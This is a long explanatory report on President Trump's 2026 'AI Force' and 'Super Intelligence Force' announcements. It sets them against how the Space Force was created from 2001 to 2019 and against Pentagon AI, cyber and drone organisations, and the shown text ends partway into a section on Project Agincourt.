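# Trump's "AI Force" proposal of September 2026: the announcement, the Space Force precedent and what came of it

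## What was proposed, and the kinds of body it could have meant

On 19 September 2026, US President Donald Trump said he was forming an "AI Force". He announced it on Truth Social, his own social media platform, in a post that also promised not to hold the AI industry back. He likened the new body to the Space Force, the newest branch of the US military, and said he would name an "AI czar" in the "near future", according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). Pantazi (2026) noted in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* that Trump offered few details of what the AI Force would do, what budget it would have or where in the government it would sit. The White House did not immediately respond to questions.

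Fifteen days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the name he now preferred for AI. It was a task force of serving officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. The group was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, listed among the members Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who ran the federal government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also listed Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

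### Five kinds of body

The word "force" is ambiguous here. The Air Force is an armed service with its own bases, ranks and uniforms, while a task force can be a dozen officials who meet once a week. A president might form, or ask Congress to form, at least five kinds of body to deal with AI. They differ greatly in who can create them, who funds them and who has to obey them.

| Kind of body | Example | Who creates it | Who pays | Whom it can give orders to |
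| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armed service | Space Force | Congress, by passing a law | Congress, in the yearly defence budget | Its own members |
| Combatant command | US Space Command | The president, through the defence secretary | Mostly the military departments that lend it forces; some activities have their own line in the defence budget | The forces on loan to it |
| Defence agency | Defense Information Systems Agency | The defence secretary | Congress, in the defence budget | Its own staff |
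| White House office | White House Office of Health Reform, under Barack Obama | The president or Congress | Congress, in the budget for the president's staff | Its own staff, unless Congress has given it more power |
| Task force | Super Intelligence Force | The president, or whichever official convenes it | Usually the members' own agencies | Nobody whom its members could not already direct |

An armed service recruits, trains and equips its own people. GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of the US Code that governs the military, lists six: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard. "Branch" is the everyday word for a service, so "a seventh branch" would mean an addition to that list. The Space Force joined it under a law that Trump signed on 20 December 2019, though ABC News gave the year as 2020. A service does not need a department of its own. The Space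 Force belongs to the Department of the Air Force and the Marine Corps to the Department of the Navy. In peacetime, the Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, outside the Pentagon.

The combatant commands, rather than the services, run most military operations. The names can be similar, but the Space Force is a service and US Space Command is a separate combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters with "broad, continuing missions" under section 161 of Title 10. It is "unified" if its forces come from two or more military departments (Army, Navy, Air Force) and "specified" if they normally come from one. The president establishes these commands through the defence secretary, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer. The president must then notify and brief Congress within 60 days, except during hostilities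 or when they are imminent.

Trump did this in his first term. On 18 December 2018, a year before the Space Force existed, he signed a memorandum of a few paragraphs directing the establishment of US Space Command and giving it the space duties of the existing US Strategic Command. Presidents can close commands in much the same way, as Obama did in January 2011 when he approved the end of US Joint Forces Command. Congress sometimes legislates for commands too, and Title 10 has separate sections for a special operations command and a cyber command.

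A combatant commander has broad power, but only over forces that the military departments have assigned. Under section 164, in GovInfo's text, that power covers operations, joint training and logistics, as well as organising the forces, suspending officers and convening courts-martial. Orders normally pass from the president to the defence secretary to the commander, bypassing the heads of the services. Each military department remains responsible for administering and supporting the forces it assigns, and the defence secretary asks Congress separately for money for some of a command's own activities, such as joint exercises. A president can therefore start a command largely with people and equipment that the services already have, whereas a new service would need its own recruits and career structure, and money from Congress to pay for them.

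The defence secretary can have a single defence agency provide a supply or service that the Army, Navy and Air Force all need. By law, the secretary need only find this "more effective, economical, or efficient", according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Secretary of Defense* (2010). The Defense Information Systems Agency, for example, runs communications and computer networks for the whole department. Its director manages a workforce and a budget but has no troops to command.

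Outside the Pentagon, the president has a staff, most of it in the Executive Office of the President. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014) traces this arrangement to a committee that told Franklin Roosevelt in 1937 that he needed help. The committee wanted a handful of assistants with "no power to make decisions or issue instructions in their own right", and Roosevelt's 1939 order creating the Executive Office kept to that idea. Presidents and Congress have both since created offices within it. Congress can give such an office legal powers. Without them, its staff have to persuade the departments or get the president to give the order.

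Congress can also restrict these offices by withholding funding, and has done so. Obama's White House had an Office of Health Reform whose director did not need Senate confirmation. In its spending law for 2014, Congress barred the use of funds for the salary and expenses of that director and three other officials, including Obama's assistant for energy and climate change. The law withheld money but did not forbid anyone to advise the president. The administration had objected to a similar ban, arguing that a president is entitled to take advice from whomever he chooses.

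A task force is the easiest of the five to set up, since its members already have jobs and salaries. It has no legal powers of its own. Ferguson, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, chaired the Federal Trade Commission before the task force existed, and the commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Kupor does not gain any of that power by serving on the task force with him. The members can agree on a plan and then each use the powers they already had. They may achieve quite a lot this way if they are senior enough and the president is paying attention.

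### What a "czar" is

"Czar" is a nickname, and US law defines no office of AI czar. The Congressional Research Service found that the press used the word partly as shorthand for an appointee's long title and partly to suggest that power was collecting in the White House. Political scientists generally use it for someone who coordinates policy from the White House or concentrates on one very large problem. The usage goes back at least to Franklin Roosevelt, whose czars of prices, production and ships appeared in a September 1942 newspaper cartoon, sharing one throne and wondering where the new economic czar would sit. Richard Nixon had an energy czar, and Bill Clinton had one for the Y2K computer bug.

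A czar's authority depends on the post he or she holds. In 2009 a witness before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee described White House czars as aides whom the president alone appoints and who ultimately answer only to him, though they may report through the chief of staff from day to day. Other czars have held ordinary Senate-confirmed posts. Obama's deputy secretary of the interior, whom reporters called the "water czar", had the authority of a deputy secretary.

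The title "czar" was used with both the AI Force and its successor, the Super Intelligence Force, but for different jobs. Chen (2026), in *Now Trump says he's creating an AI Force*, took the September promise to mean that the czar would run the new body. In October, Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, used the title for Clayton, who was already director of national intelligence, a Senate-confirmed office with authority over the intelligence agencies. Being called czar did not enlarge that authority.

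Presidents like appointing czars because it is quick. A scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that when the public wants action on a messy problem involving many departments, new programmes cost billions and reorganisations take years, but a president can name a White House czar at once, without Senate confirmation. John Podesta, who had been Clinton's chief of staff, made a more substantive case. He argued that some problems cut across many agencies, and that someone at the centre has to get those agencies to follow one strategy and be accountable for the result.

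Another scholar in the same report held, by contrast, that czars generally fail to solve the problems they take on. In this scholar's view, czars blur the lines of authority, provoke rivalries, and demoralise the officials who remain legally responsible for a policy after the czar has taken over the credit and the attention. These judgements come from people who have watched many administrations, and nobody seems to have counted the successes and failures. But they agree that the weakness of a czar with no legal powers is dependence on the president's continuing interest.

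### The AI czar post, 2024 to 2026

Trump had already had an AI czar. In December 2024, before his second term began, he named David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor and one of his most prominent fundraisers there, as White House AI and crypto czar. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) suggests that people then expected much of the job to be about cryptocurrency. Sacks would help with the deregulation Trump had promised in his campaign and act as a go-between for Trump, Congress and the agencies that deal with digital assets. In office, though, he also played a major part in shaping the administration's AI policy. He presided over a loosening of restrictions on shipments of AI chips to China, as Nandita Bose reported for Reuters, and contributed to the framework for AI legislation that the White House published in March 2026.

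Sacks's formal title was Special Advisor on AI and Crypto, according to an extract from The Verge in the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, placed the post in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sacks was a "special government employee", a status that let him keep working in the private sector but limited his government work to 130 days in any 12 months. The limit counts days worked, and Sacks did not work his consecutively, so he could have stayed for more than a year without breaking it. The Verge noted that, more than a year after his appointment, people had begun to ask why he was still there.

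On 26 March 2026 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had "used up that time". He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of industry and academic experts, as co-chair with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The council can make recommendations on technology, including AI, but it does not run anything. As Pantazi noted, Sacks remained influential there, and the White House did not then plan to fill his old job.

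Responsibility for AI policy then passed to several officials who also had other duties. In June Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a team "taking shape on the fly". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic. Bessent, whose Treasury did not oversee AI testing, had become a contact for companies worried about AI safety. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing the work of Sacks and of Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, who was about to leave. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough, the kind of dispute that presidents appoint czars to settle.

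It is less clear how much Wiles filled the gap. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published after she had left the chief of staff's job, called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months and said she had marshalled all these departments. But in June, during those eight months, Axios had written that she was not typically involved in AI policy day to day. Perhaps her role grew over the summer. In any case, she did the work as chief of staff, and the post of AI czar had been empty for almost six months when Trump promised a new one on 19 September.

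## How the Space Force was created, 2001 to 2019

The Space Force, which Trump gave as his model for the AI Force, became law 21 months after he first mentioned it publicly. A government commission had raised the possibility of a separate space corps in 2001, and the House of Representatives had voted for one in 2017, against the wishes of Trump's White House.

### Early proposals, 1981 to 2016

For decades, critics of the US military's space programmes complained that nobody was in charge of them. *Space Force Déjà Vu* (2019), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, traces one round of this criticism to the spring of 1981, when officials in the new Reagan administration began pressing for a review. Satellite costs were rising sharply, some 50 military organisations were working on space without coordination, and the Soviet programme seemed to be advancing quickly. The review led to the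 first US Space Command, a combatant command. Air Force Space Command, a separate body within the Air Force, supplied most of the people and satellites and later became the Space Force.

In its defence law for fiscal year 2000, Congress set up a commission to study how the government managed military and intelligence work in space. People usually call it the Rumsfeld commission, after its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary the month it reported. Congress asked it to weigh, in particular, an independent military department for space and a corps within the Air Force.

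After six months of work, the Commission to Assess United States National Security Space Management and Organization warned in its *Executive Summary*, dated 11 January 2001, of a "Space Pearl Harbor", meaning a surprise attack on American satellites. It considered a reorganised Air Force best suited to run the space forces in the near term. A Space Corps inside the Air Force "may be appropriate" in the "mid term", and there might be a separate department in the longer term, but the commission recommended neither for the time being. It set no dates for these stages and did not estimate what any of the options would cost.

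Over the next fifteen years officials tried smaller changes. Todd Harrison, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, listed several. The Pentagon opened a National Security Space Office and closed it in 2010. It made one official the "executive agent for space", a post that later became "principal DoD space advisor", which had little power to make decisions. Another commission recommended reorganisation in 2008. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found space responsibilities scattered across some 60 organisations (Harrison 2017, *Is Congress Creating a Military Space Corps?*). The two counts may have used different definitions, but there is no sign that the problem of 1981 had gone away.

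### The Space Corps fight of 2017

Two members of the House Armed Services Committee then tried to create the new service by law. Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, chaired the subcommittee that handled space, and Jim Cooper of Tennessee was its senior Democrat. They proposed a Space Corps within the Department of the Air Force, just as the Marine Corps is within the Department of the Navy. The proposal was section 1601 of the House version of the fiscal year 2018 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy.

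The executive branch opposed the Space Corps. The day before the House began debating the bill, Defence Secretary Jim Mattis and Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson wrote to Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican who was trying to remove the provision. Mattis did not want to add "additional organizational and administrative tail" to the Pentagon while he was trying to get the existing services to work together, CNN (2017) reported. Wilson wrote that the Air Force had only 2,500 "true space operators", too few to justify a headquarters like that of the Marines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mattis, Wilson Register Opposition to Space Corps*. The White House called the idea "premature" because the Pentagon was still studying its options. The House passed the bill with the Space Corps in it on 14 July 2017, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Opposes Space Corps* (2017).

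The Senate instead expressly banned a Space Corps in its version of the bill. While negotiators from the two chambers prepared to reconcile the bills, Mattis wrote to Congress again. His letter of 17 October, *Letter from the Secretary of Defense to Congressional Committees (Heartburn Letter)* (Mattis, 2017), listed his concerns about the NDAA, including the Space Corps. The negotiators dropped the Space Corps from the compromise of 8 November.

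Rogers and Cooper lost the name and the separate status, but they won much else. SpacePolicyOnline's *No Space Corps in Final FY2018 NDAA* reported that Congress abolished the advisory post, a Pentagon space council and a three-month-old Air Force staff job for space, which the negotiators dismissed as a "hastily-developed half-measure". Congress also gave the commander of Air Force Space Command a six-year term and sole authority to organise, train and equip the Air Force's space forces, the main job of an armed service. It told the deputy defence secretary to hire an outside research centre with no ties to the Air Force to draw up a road map for a separate military department for space. The Hill's *Why the military's Space Corps isn't dead yet* noted that this went further than the House's original plan, which had kept the corps under the Air Force. The final report was due by 31 December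 2018.

Harrison thought at the time that the compromise laid the groundwork for a future Space Corps, and he was right. Section 1601 of the final act added a section on Air Force Space Command to Title 10. Two years later Congress moved that section, renumbered it and replaced its text with text establishing the Space Force.

### From Trump's remark to his directive, March 2018 to February 2019

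Trump first raised the idea in public on 13 March 2018, in a speech to Marines at the Miramar air station near San Diego. He told them that, while talking about all the government's work in space, he had said it might need a new force. "I was not really serious", he said, but he had then decided it was a great idea (Trump, 2018, *Remarks to United States Troops at Marine Corps Air Station Miramar, California*). The audience laughed. His White House had opposed the House's Space Corps eight months earlier, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump Talks Mars, Rockets, Space Force* (2018) pointed out on the day of the speech that he did not mention it.

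Trump gave the order on 18 June at a meeting of the National Space Council, a White House body chaired by Vice President Mike Pence. He said he was directing the Pentagon to begin "the process necessary to establish a space force as the sixth branch", and that it would be "separate but equal" to the Air Force. He asked General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to carry out the order, and Dunford replied, "We got it." Trump gave this order aloud, and the directive he signed at the end of the meeting was about managing traffic in orbit instead.

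Seven weeks later, on 9 August, Pence (2018) announced the administration's four-step plan in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future Of The U.S. Military*: a new combatant command for space, a community of space specialists drawn from all the services, an agency to develop satellites faster, and a civilian assistant secretary to oversee the growth of the new branch. The force would "not be built from scratch", Pence said, because tens of thousands of people already ran or supported American space systems. He accepted that Congress would have to act, and said the administration would seek the legal authority in the NDAA before the end of 2019. Officials, he said, were already working with Rogers, Cooper and the leaders of the House committee from both parties.

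Pence wanted a full combatant command and, by 2020, a separate department. But the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which Trump signed four days after Pence's speech, authorised only a US Space Command subordinate to the existing Strategic Command. The inconsistencies between the plans had "puzzled some observers", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward the Creation of a U.S. "Space Force"* (2018). Others, more accurately as it turned out, saw the proposals as opening positions in a long negotiation with Congress.

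The administration started with the part it could do alone, ordering a full US Space Command in a memorandum of 18 December 2018. SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump Orders Establishment of Unified Combatant U.S. Space Command* reported that the White House and the Pentagon believed they did not need Congress's approval for this. Congress would still have to confirm a commander and provide money.

On 19 February 2019 Trump signed Space Policy Directive 4, instructing the Pentagon to do what it could under existing authority and to draft a bill for Congress that would create the Space Force as a sixth branch, within the Department of the Air Force. Trump had retreated from "separate but equal" to a plan close to the one Rogers and Cooper had proposed two years before. A separate department remained possible, and the defence secretary would review the idea periodically.

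The directive required the Pentagon's bill to cover military space personnel from all the services and all the major programmes for buying military space systems, but not NASA, the weather and ocean agency NOAA, or the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates spy satellites. Trump also asked for a civilian under secretary for space and a senior officer who would sit on the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The following month the administration asked in its budget for $306 million and 827 positions in 2020 to start the service, the combatant command and a space development agency. It expected the service to grow to about 15,000 people.

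### The arguments for and against

Supporters of a separate service thought the Air Force favoured aircraft over space. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Personnel Requirements and Costs of New Military Space Organizations* (2019) summarised their evidence. Spending on buying aircraft and space systems fell when defence budgets shrank, but aircraft spending grew much faster when budgets rose again. Officers who specialised in space had few chances to become generals and no career path of their own, so there were few senior people to argue for space when the Pentagon divided up its money. Supporters argued that in a separate service, space officers could rise to the top and would think about defence problems in new ways. Some also wanted the country to be better prepared to fight offensively in space.

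Opponents doubted that a new organisation would help and expected it to add overhead and bureaucracy. Some feared that a service built around space warfare would press for weapons and doctrines that the country did not need and that could even endanger it. Opponents also thought nobody had shown a need for offensive operations in space, and they wanted a full plan with clear objectives before Congress created anything. Mattis also worried about integration, since satellites mostly support forces on land, at sea and in the air.

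The Budget Office estimated that the Defence Department, excluding the intelligence agencies, had about 23,000 full-time positions in space activities or their support, 93 per cent of them in the Department of the Air Force. This made a space service easy to assemble, but it weakened the complaint about fragmentation, because most of the people already answered to one secretary and the largest outside organisation, the National Reconnaissance Office, would not join the new service. The argument about careers and budgets is stronger because it would hold even if space officers were not spread across organisations.

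### The rival cost estimates

The cost estimates ranged widely, partly because they covered different things. Harrison (2018) estimated that a Space Corps inside the Air Force would have a total annual budget of $11.3 billion, with all but about $0.3 billion coming from existing accounts. The new money would pay for roughly 1,700 headquarters and overhead staff in a workforce of 27,300.

The Budget Office did its work at the request of the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. It took the existing positions as given, since moving someone from one service to another does not change what the person costs. It then added up the extra jobs that a service would need in order to be a service:

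- a staff of 100 to 150 for the service's chief
- a headquarters of 1,000 to 2,600
- 30 to 40 people on the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs
- 500 to 1,000 people posted to the ten combatant commands
- 1,900 to 2,100 recruiters and trainers
- 550 to 900 people for finance, personnel and similar work

This comes to between 4,100 and 6,800 new positions on top of the existing 22,900, an increase of 18 to 30 per cent, with no new satellites or weapons. The increase is this large because some kinds of overhead are almost as big in a small service as in a large one. The Marine Corps is about a third the size of the Navy or the Air Force, but its headquarters staff is about as large as theirs.

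| Estimate | What it covered | Additional cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harrison, 2018 | A Space Corps inside the Air Force | About $0.3 billion a year |
| Pentagon, 2019 | The administration's proposed space organisations | $0.5 billion a year |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2019 | A service inside the Air Force | $0.8 to $1.3 billion a year, plus $1.1 to $3.0 billion once |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2019 | A service, a combatant command and a development agency | $1.1 to $1.9 billion a year, plus $1.8 to $4.7 billion once |

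The Pentagon's figure comes from the Association of Defense Communities (2019), a group for places with military bases. On the day the Budget Office published its report, acting Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan told senators that $2 billion was "overstated", according to The Hill's *CBO confirms nearly $2 billion Space Force price tag*. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO's Cost Estimate for Space Force Much Higher than DOD's* warned that it was not clear the two sides were using the same assumptions. The Budget Office left out the cost of any new capability, so its figures were probably at the low end for a growing service. In June it published an updated estimate of $3.6 billion for a Space Corps inside the Air Force, including $2.3 billion for recurring personnel costs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBO Sets Space Corps Estimate at $3.6 Billion*.

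### The law of 20 December 2019

The combatant command, US Space Command, came before the Space Force. Defence Secretary Mark Esper signed the documents establishing it in the White House Rose Garden on 29 August 2019, with General Jay Raymond, who already ran Air Force Space Command, in charge. Trump said at the ceremony that the Space Force would soon follow.

Congress created the Space Force in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, a law of 1,976 pages that authorised $738 billion. Trump badly wanted the new branch, but he needed votes from Democrats, who had controlled the House since January 2019. In exchange, they got a measure unrelated to space, 12 weeks of paid parental leave for federal workers, the first such guarantee for the federal workforce. The U.S. Air Force's *With the stroke of a pen, U.S. Space Force becomes a reality* listed the two together among the law's most prominent elements.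 The Democrats may not have given up very much, since Cooper, a fellow Democrat, had helped design the Space Corps in 2017.

Trump signed the act at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington, on 20 December 2019. It established the first new armed service since 1947, when the Air Force separated from the Army, according to the Department of War's *Trump Signs Law Establishing U.S. Space Force*. The "2020" in the act's title refers to the fiscal year, which may be why ABC News misdated the Space Force's creation.

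In the statute, Congress declared that "Air Force Space Command is hereby redesignated as the United States Space Force", a provision printed with *The United States Space Force* in the U.S. Code. The new service became an armed force within the Department of the Air Force. Its functions are to secure American freedom of operation in space and to carry out "prompt and sustained space operations", a phrase the Rumsfeld commission used in 2001.

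Congress created the post of chief of space operations to lead the Space Force. The president appoints a general to the post for a four-year term with the Senate's consent. The chief answers to the secretary of the Air Force and joined the Joint Chiefs of Staff one year after the law took effect. To avoid a gap, Congress let the serving commander of Air Force Space Command become chief without a new appointment and continue to lead US Space Command for up to a year. Raymond therefore became the first chief on the day Trump signed the law.

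Most of the remaining provisions kept the change small. The secretary of the Air Force was to assign Air Force members to the new service within the personnel numbers already authorised, and the act ruled out additional military posts for setting it up. Space Force members would count as Air Force members for pay, benefits and retirement. The act did not require any base or facility to move. The secretary had 18 months to make the changes and had to brief the defence committees every 60 days until March 2023.

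This was less than Trump had asked for. His directive had called for space personnel from every service, but the law at first moved only members of the Air Force. After warnings that the overhead of a new service would require thousands of extra people, Congress also refused to authorise any extra military posts for it, though a later Congress could do so.

### The first members

Only part of Air Force Space Command's staff came under the Space Force at first. The other 10,000 or so, including contractors, stayed with the Air Force until further notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Established as Trump Signs NDAA*. Officials planned to add space specialists from the Army and Navy over time but did not say how large the service could become. The Fourteenth Air Force became Space Operations Command and kept its commander, and its Air Force staff were assigned to the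 renamed command, according to U.S. Space Force's *14th Air Force Redesignated as Space Operations Command*.

### What made it possible

Congress could create the Space Force largely by renaming Air Force Space Command, which already had a commander, a headquarters, bases, satellites, thousands of trained people and, since 2017, legal authority over the Air Force's space forces. A service without such a predecessor would have had to recruit its members or take them from several organizations reluctant to give them up.

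Rough agreement on what the service was for also helped. Space is a physical place, and military work there consists mostly of launching, operating and maintaining satellites. The Budget Office could find the operating forces by searching a Pentagon database for positions marked as space operations, and Trump's directive could name the agencies that would stay out. People argued over borderline cases such as spy satellites, but that did not stop anyone from drafting a law.

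The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) also helped supporters, because they could keep what they had won one year and try again the next for what they had not. In the law for 2018 they strengthened Air Force Space Command and ordered the road map. In the law for 2019 they got a subordinate space command, and in the law for 2020 they got the Space Force itself. The bill was also large enough to leave room for a bargain over parental leave.

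Trump signed the law 21 months and one week after his speech at Miramar, 18 months after his order to the Pentagon, 29 months after the House voted for a Space Corps, and almost 19 years after the Rumsfeld commission's report. His support probably made a real difference, because it turned the Pentagon and the White House from opponents of the idea into its sponsors. But the House had already written and passed a version of the law before he spoke at Miramar. The Air Force had needed three years of hearings before Congress created it.

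## Military bodies for AI, cyber operations and drones, 2018 to 2026

In September 2026 the US military had no AI organisation comparable to Air Force Space Command, which Congress had renamed to create the Space Force. The Pentagon had an AI office with staff but no troops, a combatant command for cyber operations whose people belonged to the existing services, and plans for another command to handle drones. Three months before Trump's post, the Senate had turned down a new armed service for cyber operations.

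### The Pentagon's AI offices

Deputy Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by memorandum in June 2018, nine days after Trump told the Pentagon to start work on a Space Force. The centre's job was to help the services adopt AI. It had a three-star director but no forces to command. Early projects included predicting when helicopters would need repairs and mapping wildfires from the air.

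The centre lasted about four years. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, Joe Biden's deputy defence secretary, ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By June 2022 the new office had absorbed the centre, the Pentagon's chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers. Since August 2025 the office has answered to Emil Michael, the chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering (Gallego, 2026). Trump later put him on the Super Intelligence Force.

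Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised this work again in January 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's briefing for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes three coordinated memoranda of 9 January on AI, data and innovation. ("Department of War" has been the administration's secondary name for the Defence Department since September 2025.) In the AI strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) instructed senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of the defence agencies to bring AI into the organisations they already ran.

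The strategy included six projects the Pentagon had not previously disclosed, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In one, Swarm Forge, elite combat units would work with technology companies to find new ways to fight with AI and against it. In another, Agent Network, developers would build semi-autonomous software to help staff plan campaigns, select targets and strike them.

In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* reported that every combatant command used Maven, an AI system from Palantir that puts information for commanders on a digital map. Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg wanted to make Maven a "program of record", which would give it stable funding. Such wide use of AI makes it hard to decide who would belong in an AI service. Space operators were easy to count, but a search of Pentagon records for AI users would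 return a large part of the military. A service could still take the specialists who build and maintain the systems, but many of them are civilians or contractors, and the commands would have to borrow them back.

### The campaign for a Cyber Force

Cyber operations are easier to separate from the rest of the military. US Cyber Command, a full combatant command since May 2018, defends military networks and attacks those of adversaries. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit and train its teams, roughly 6,000 people in total, and assign them to the command. Campaigners for a Cyber Force think the services do this badly.

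Erica Lonergan and Mark Montgomery set out the case in detail in March 2024 for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They had interviewed more than 75 serving and retired officers with experience of cyber operations. Their argument runs through a military career:

- **Recruitment:** cyber work is no service's first priority, and the services offer recruits very different incentives to take it up.
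- **Training:** the services do not coordinate their courses, so people arrive at Cyber Command with uneven skills that may not match the jobs waiting for them.
- **Promotion:** the services built their promotion systems to judge people who fight on land, at sea or in the air, and good cyber operators can lose out.
- **Retention:** skilled people leave, partly because of this and partly because private companies want them.

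Cyber Command can complain about all four problems but has limited power to fix them, because the services control careers. Lonergan and Montgomery therefore wanted a separate service, starting with about 10,000 people. Supporters of the Space Force had made much the same argument about space officers in the Air Force. The evidence is mostly testimony from 75 officers, whose accounts of the problems are convincing but do not show that a new service would solve them.

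Opponents point out that every service has to defend its own networks and the computers in its ships, aircraft and vehicles. Each would still need cyber specialists after losing many of them to a Cyber Force, and might then compete with it for the same recruits. A new service would also add overhead, which weighs most heavily on a small service, and a Cyber Force of 10,000 would be smaller than the Space Force is now. The reorganisation would take up several years of senior officers' attention while Chinese and Russian hacking continued.

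Many of these opponents accept that the supply of people is poor, but they would rather give Cyber Command more control over it. Their model is US Special Operations Command, which Congress created in the 1980s with its own budget and the power to buy equipment and set training standards. Its members still belong to the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps. The Pentagon has been moving this way with a plan called CYBERCOM 2.0, which includes new readiness standards for the teams the services supply.

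Congress has mostly asked for studies. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, it told the Pentagon to have the National Academies examine other ways of organising cyber forces, including a separate service. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who had been pressing the idea for several years, later tried to create one through an amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The amendment narrowly failed, Novelly (2026) reported on 12 June in *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*.

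The vote almost certainly took place in the Senate Armed Services Committee, where Gillibrand sits. The committee finished the bill on 11 June, and the full Senate had not begun to debate it. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. On a panel of that size, a few senators could have reversed a narrow defeat.

Gillibrand's amendment would have placed the new service in the Department of the Army. Lonergan and Montgomery had recommended the same arrangement, probably because the Departments of the Navy and the Air Force already contain two services each and the Department of the Army only one. A Cyber Force there would have had a civilian secretary and a support system from the start.

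In its summary of the bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee instead called for another review, an independent look at whether Cyber Command is "adequately organized and resourced" for its growing responsibilities. It also proposed a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks, and a trial in which contractors would carry out limited cyber operations under the command's authority.

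The close vote is mildly encouraging for an AI service, since nearly half of those voting seem to have been willing to create a seventh branch. But the Cyber Force proposal lost even with a combatant command that needed its people, a workforce that could be counted and several years of published argument behind it, none of which an AI Force had in September 2026.

### From a drone group to a drone command

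Senators were more receptive to a command for drones and other robotic weapons. The Pentagon already had a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which, according to Gallego's letter, was with US Special Operations Command under Lieutenant General Stephen Marks. Gallego asked, among other things, whether the group had anyone assigned to prevent civilian harm. According to Inside Government Contracts, the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the group's funding from about $226 million to about $54 billion. Across the department, the Pentagon would spend nearly $74 billion on drones and defences against them.

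Hegseth's first plan for a command was fairly modest. On 29 April 2026 he told the House Armed Services Committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, meaning a headquarters under an existing combatant command.

The Senate committee went further on 11 June with a bill that would permit the Pentagon to set up a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star general, the highest rank in peacetime. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* noted that the command would be the first new combatant command since Space Command in 2019. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it would also focus on buying equipment faster.

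Sources disagree on whether this provision requires the Pentagon to create the command or only allows it to. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the committee recommended that the Senate "mandate" the command. The committee's own summary, which is the better guide, uses the word "permitting", and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* also describes the provision as leaving the decision to the Pentagon.

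Hegseth meanwhile tried to put one person in charge of buying drones. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) described a new manager for uncrewed systems who reported directly to Feinberg and covered all ground vehicles, all small aircraft and almost all sea vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gave this manager oversight of the missions and money of both the Autonomous Warfare Group and a separate counter-drone task force. The staff of both bodies stayed where they were.

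On 30 September, in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. The speech came 11 days after Trump's post about an AI Force, but the Pentagon would probably have announced the command without the post, because Hegseth had promised a smaller version in April and senators had proposed a full one in June. The command also differs in scope from the AI Force. It is for uncrewed weapons, many of which contain little AI, and it would have no role in overseeing AI companies or civilian uses of the technology.

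### The memo of 30 November

Hegseth gave the work to a team called Project Agincourt, named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, became its chief executive, taking leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who had developed uncrewed systems for special operations, became chief operating officer. Both report directly to Hegseth.

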